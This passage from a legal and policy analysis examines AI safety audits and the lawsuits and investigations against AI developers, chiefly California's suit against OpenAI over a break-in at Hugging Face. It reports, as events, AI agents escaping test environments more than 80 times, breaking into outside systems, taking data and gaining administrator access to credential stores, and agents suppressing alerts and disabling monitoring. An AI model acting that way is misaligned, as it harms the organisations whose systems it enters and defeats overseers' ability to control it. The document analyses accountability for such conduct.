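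The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for planning an audit, gathering evidence and staying independent, and much of this would carry over to AI. No accepted standard exists for how robust a bioweapons filter should be or when a model is too deceptive to use, which is partly why Cotra wants evidence published before people rely on auditors' verdicts. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside testers, has a standard called AEF-1, which SecureBio says it follows and expands on. The standard may make evaluators' work more consistent, but it won't settle how much risk is acceptable.

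The lack of standards is a serious problem when auditors judge whether a company is safe, but a much smaller one when they check whether it kept a specific promise. If a framework says that two outside firms will each spend 100 hours attacking a filter, an auditor can find out whether they did so without a theory of alignment. The problem becomes serious again when a framework requires only "sufficient" safeguards, because the auditor must then either accept the company's judgment or rely on its own.

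### Leaks and lawsuits

Developers also worry about what auditors might reveal. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found third parties caused 247 security incidents at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. As an example, they report that an insider at Amazon Web Services, which hosted data for the bank Capital One, noticed a badly configured system during a compliance review and later used the weakness to reach sensitive banking data.

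Companies can reduce this risk by vetting auditors, logging every file they open and keeping the most sensitive material in a secure room. Embedded assessments may be safer than remote ones because the company doesn't have to give access over the internet. Illinois lets developers restrict copying and note-taking. These limits are reasonable for model weights or details of security systems, but an auditor who can't take notes on ordinary approval records will struggle to defend a finding that the company disputes.

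Audit reports also create legal risk. A federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on its breach, and an AI developer's audit report could likewise become evidence against the developer. Cooley warns that such reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" by exposing gaps between policies and practice. A report showing that managers knew of a danger and did nothing could help prove negligence. Employees may also say less to auditors if they think a court will read their words. Illinois exempts auditors' working papers held by the state from public records requests, but that wouldn't stop a court from ordering a company to produce them.

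A company could hire a law firm to do the review and claim legal privilege, which can keep communications between lawyers and clients out of court. It couldn't easily claim privilege over the Illinois audit, because the act requires it to publish the report. Privilege would defeat much of the purpose of a voluntary review, because outsiders can't rely on findings they aren't allowed to see.

Audits are meant to produce evidence, so the chance that some of it will be awkward is no reason to avoid them altogether. A stronger objection is that voluntary audits are unfair, because a company that invites scrutiny takes on legal risks that its less open competitors avoid. Illinois removes most of this disadvantage by requiring audits of every large developer, although a company below the revenue threshold can still decline.

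### What internal auditors can add

Many large companies have an internal audit team that checks other departments and reports to the board instead of to those departments' managers. At an AI developer, such a team could check year-round whether the company's practice matches its framework. It would know which records exist and would pose less risk of leaks than an outside firm. Homewood and colleagues recommend an internal compliance review before an outside one, so that the company can fix problems early and the outside reviewer needs less time.

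Internal auditors are particularly well placed to check whether warnings reach the right people. In late May 2026, one OpenAI team saw warning signs that did not reach those people. An internal audit in June that traced what had happened to a few warnings might have exposed this failure before the attack on Hugging Face.

Outsiders have less reason to trust internal auditors than external ones, because the company pays internal auditors' salaries and decides what to publish. But internal auditors' working papers would give an outside auditor dated evidence from the time of each decision. The Illinois auditor must already assess a developer's internal controls, and could start by testing some of the internal team's findings.

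## Investigations and lawsuits

Outside auditors see a developer's internal records only if the developer agrees or a law requires it, as an Illinois law will from 2028. Government lawyers can demand those records in an investigation. If the records show that a company misled the public about safety, the government can take the company to court under laws much older than any safety framework.

### How a safety statement becomes evidence

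A deception case needs a statement by the company, proof that the company acted differently, and a law against misleading people. Suppose a developer writes in a system card that staff supervise every test of its hacking agents, but its logs show that nobody supervised the weekend tests. The card and the logs would make up most of the case against the developer.

A company's statements about safety are easy to prove because they are public and dated, but evidence of its conduct is usually inside the company. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, partly for assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. In the complaint, the Florida Attorney General claimed personal knowledge only of the company's public statements and made every other allegation "upon information and belief". Lawyers use this phrase for things they have reason to believe but can't yet prove.

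A company might argue that its safety documents contribute to a public debate and that free speech protects them. Nike made a similar argument in California after an activist, Marc Kasky, sued it over its statements about working conditions in the factories that made its shoes. In 2002, the state's supreme court ruled by four votes to three that the statements were commercial speech, so his lawsuit could proceed. Nike settled in 2003, before any court had decided whether the statements were true. A system card seems at least as commercial, because the company is describing its own product to possible customers. The free speech argument would be stronger for an essay about the dangers of AI in general.

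A court can test a specific claim such as "we supervise every run", but judges tend to dismiss vague ones such as "we take safety seriously" as puffery. Promises are harder to judge, because breaking one doesn't prove that the company was lying when it made the promise. However, a company that kept advertising a promise it had abandoned would be misleading people.

### California's case against OpenAI

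In September 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). On 16 November, he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the nonprofit and the business it controls.

California Attorney General Bonta's central claim in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is that OpenAI's conduct did not match its public statements. He alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, and that it described its monitoring as robust and its test environments as secure enough to hold the models. He argues, however, that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, tested them in a "flawed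 and exploitable" environment, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped.

OpenAI's own documents support some of this, including its account of the warning signs in May and its admission that it had not monitored every run in which models used tools. How damaging that admission is depends largely on the exact wording of OpenAI's earlier statements. It would be strong evidence against the company if it had promised "constant" oversight, but if it had promised only "robust" monitoring, it could argue that monitoring can be robust without covering everything.

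Bonta also accuses OpenAI of failing to follow "its own internal policies". He doesn't name them in the complaint's introduction, and they may differ from OpenAI's published frameworks. Breaking a private policy doesn't deceive people who didn't know about it, but the policy could show what OpenAI itself considered necessary for safe testing. Breaking it would then make the company's public assurances harder to defend.

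Bonta objects that OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes" safeguards while experimenting with its models. But developers need versions that rarely refuse requests in order to measure dangerous abilities. A better complaint is that OpenAI removed safeguards without making sure the test environment could contain the models. If a court treated removing refusals as wrong in itself, developers would have a reason to run less informative tests.

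### The 80 incidents and the subpoenas

OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's report on the complaint. Some of the others may have been minor or affected no one outside the company. OpenAI had no general duty to publish a complete list, so the gap alone does not prove deception. The gap would be much more serious if OpenAI had led people to believe it knew of only 27.

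*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists several incidents from the complaint. In one, agents took data from Australian government websites. In another, they gained administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's own passwords and keys. OpenAI has warned dozens of organizations that its agents entered their systems. The state alleges that some of those agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses.

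Bonta claims that OpenAI "thwarted" his investigation by refusing to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation of obstruction. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, the state had received almost none of the internal records that could settle the case, such as test logs, messages between staff and the decisions of the Safety Advisory Group.

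Those records could also clarify who discovered the attack. In July, OpenAI said publicly that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity. Bonta writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it, days after the attack. Both accounts could be true if an internal alert started the search and Hugging Face then linked the activity to the attack. If not, OpenAI's messages from that week should show which account is wrong.

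### OpenAI's response

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports published since the break-in, stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to do so.

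Pusateri is right that the problem is wider than OpenAI, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes. This is a fair point about whom the state chose to sue, but it doesn't answer the deception claim, which depends on whether OpenAI's own statements about its testing were false. And if every lab knew that agents might escape, it is harder for OpenAI to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the attack.

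OpenAI's improvements since July may help it when a judge decides what to order. Bonta wants the court to make the company change its practices, and OpenAI can argue that it already has. The improvements help less with the allegation about earlier statements, because better monitoring in September doesn't show that OpenAI described its monitoring accurately in June.

### Why the state didn't rely on SB 53

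The caption of the complaint cites only California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. The introduction doesn't mention SB 53, and press reports of the suit describe no claim under it, although SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework and forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

If OpenAI broke SB 53, the state could still in principle use that violation to support an unfair competition claim in the case. The Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, and a practice can be unlawful because it breaks another statute.

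The older law is easier for the state to use. The state has to show only that a statement was likely to deceive the public, not that it concerned a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it or that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone. The older law also has no equivalent of SB 53's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith. The state can bring claims over the previous four years, while SB 53 took effect only in January 2026. By using the older law, Bonta also avoids the disputes over which document is OpenAI's legal framework and whether testing counts as "large-scale internal deployment".

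The state can also argue that OpenAI's testing was unfair even if nobody relied on its promises. Hugging Face, for example, bore the cost of an experiment that it hadn't agreed to and couldn't have prevented. This argument could succeed against a developer that had published almost nothing, but it would be little help in checking whether the developer had followed its framework.

To prove a public nuisance, the state must show a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right shared by a community or a considerable number of people. Bonta warns of danger to anything connected to the internet. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state fears rogue agents could interfere with power grids, hospitals and financial institutions. OpenAI will probably reply that its agents broke into particular organizations and that fear of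 something much worse is not yet a nuisance. That seems a reasonable defense, though the number of incidents weakens it.

| Law | What the government must prove | Money | Other remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer broke a duty in the law, such as following its framework | Up to $1 million per violation | No power to block a release |
| Unfair Competition Law | The practice was unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive the public | Up to $2,500 per violation, plus the return of money taken improperly | A court order to change the practice |
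| Public nuisance law | The conduct substantially and unreasonably interferes with a shared public right | The cost of removing the danger | A court order to remove the danger |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | The company misled consumers about something that matters to them, or harmed them unfairly | Usually no fine for a first violation | An order that can last 20 years |

The state may also have had a more direct route. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, Bonta approved the change under a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to a Politico report relayed by Drecksler (2026). If OpenAI broke the agreement, the state could try to enforce it without showing that the public had been misled. The caption doesn't cite the agreement.

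### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic but has not accused either company of breaking the law. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the investigation began that summer and that the agency had confirmed sending subpoenas over possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies. Anthropic has said the investigation could lead to significant costs and to changes in how it designs its models.

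Federal law lets the FTC act against "unfair or deceptive" practices. The agency considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and affect their choices. In 2020, it accused the video-calling company Zoom of making a precise claim that its own system's design contradicted: Zoom told users that it protected their meetings with end-to-end encryption, but it kept keys that could give it access to them.

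A false claim about how a company tests AI agents may be harder to challenge under this law. Zoom's customers cared whether Zoom could listen to their calls, but a ChatGPT subscriber might not have canceled after learning that OpenAI's test environment was weak, because the danger fell mostly on other people. The FTC would have a stronger case if a developer had told business customers that its agents could not act outside their instructions, since those customers run the agents on their own systems.

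Zoom paid no fine but agreed to a security program with outside assessments every two years, which is close to what many people want from AI developers. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim unless the company also broke a specific rule or ignored a formal warning, but it can seek large fines from a company that breaks an earlier order. Facebook settled FTC charges about its privacy promises in 2012, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that settlement, about 9% of its previous year's revenue. The main effect of a first FTC case against an AI developer might therefore be to turn voluntary promises into an order that the agency can enforce.

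### Other suits built on companies' own words

Florida's suit more directly challenges OpenAI's safety claims about its main product, ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General alleges that the company ignored warnings and released a chatbot that encourages self-harm and violence while "falsely assuring users it was safe". PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists ten claims, including deceptive practices and fraudulent misrepresentation, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Florida also sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. Because consumers use ChatGPT themselves, it should be easier to show that assurances about its safety mattered to them than to show the same for assurances about an internal test.

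In November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under the same Unfair Competition Law that Bonta used. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' warnings about AI instead of their reassurances. It cites, for example, a statement in Anthropic's share registration documents that a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. The nonprofits argue that the companies know they cannot reliably control their systems and keep developing them anyway.

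Unlike Bonta, the nonprofits must show that they lost money or property because of the practice, as the Unfair Competition Law has required of private plaintiffs since 2004. Most people who worry about a future catastrophe haven't yet lost anything. Even if the nonprofits win, they can't collect civil penalties, which are available only to public officials.

### What a lawsuit can uncover

Once a case is under way, each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can punish a party that refuses. In California's case, the state could ask who knew in May that agents had reached the internet, who decided to restart the tests in July, and who approved the public statements about oversight. Akerman, a law firm, notes that California and New York still have no clear way to verify that a developer follows its framework. A lawsuit can verify this for a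 company already under suspicion, but lawsuits are too slow and expensive to check every developer routinely.

OpenAI's reported answers to the subpoenas show that a state with the power to demand records may not get them quickly. The state can ask a judge to enforce a subpoena, but the company can contest it. European officials learned of the break-in more easily. OpenAI disclosed it to the European Union's AI Office, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an article from the legal research institute LawAI.

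The public may see little of what the state obtains. Courts can seal trade secrets, and most civil cases settle before trial, often without the company admitting anything. Bonta could still make publishing the main facts a condition of any settlement.

### Slow cases and uncertain fines

Bonta filed his suit about four months after the attack, but a judgment could take years. California sued Johnson & Johnson in 2016 over deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, and an appeals court ruled on the case in 2022. A public nuisance case over lead paint, joined by several California cities and counties, lasted 19 years before three companies settled for $305 million in 2019. OpenAI had already deactivated the main model behind the Hugging Face break-in by September 2026, so any final judgment will concern systems no longer in use. But a judge could order some changes sooner, and an order about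 monitoring could cover future models.

The size of any fine depends mostly on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the maximum for both defendants together would be $400,000 (80 × $2,500 × 2), less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. Because a deception case is about misleading statements, a court could instead count each time one reached the public. In the Johnson & Johnson case, the trial judge counted about 275,000 deceptive communications and set a penalty of $1,250 for each, or $344 million in total. The appeals court reduced this to $302 million.

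A similar method could produce a very large penalty for a company with as many users as OpenAI. A million violations at $2,500 each would come to $2.5 billion. But a court may well not count violations that way for a blog post about test environments, especially if few customers had read it. Bonta is also asking for the profits from the alleged violations, but these will be hard to calculate because OpenAI never sold the research model that was mainly responsible.

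### The incentive to say less

Lawsuits over published statements may lead developers to publish fewer of them. According to Boone, Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's October report that internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its later finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A competitor that had never looked for these problems, or had not disclosed them, would have given Bonta less to quote. The nonprofits' use of Anthropic's warnings creates the same incentive.

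Nike reacted this way after the 2002 ruling, withholding its next corporate responsibility report and limiting its public statements on the subject. It didn't publish another full report until 2005, when it also named more than 700 of its supplier factories. The ruling seems to have kept about three years of information from the public, though it didn't end disclosure permanently.

SB 53 requires large AI developers to keep publishing, but they can still make their documents less specific. LawAI found that OpenAI and Anthropic had responded to AB 2013, a California law on disclosing training data, with statements that appeared "high-level and general". The companies may have been worried about trade secrets or lawsuits, but either way, their statements show how little a company may publish when a law doesn't specify how much detail to give.

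Withholding information also carries legal risks. Bonta faults OpenAI for withholding information as well as for misleading people, and a statement can deceive by leaving out an important fact. A vague description of its monitoring may not protect a developer that knows agents have repeatedly switched that monitoring off. Courts and regulators could further reduce the incentive to stay silent with lower penalties for companies that find and promptly disclose their own failures, and higher penalties for companies whose failures emerge only through a subpoena.
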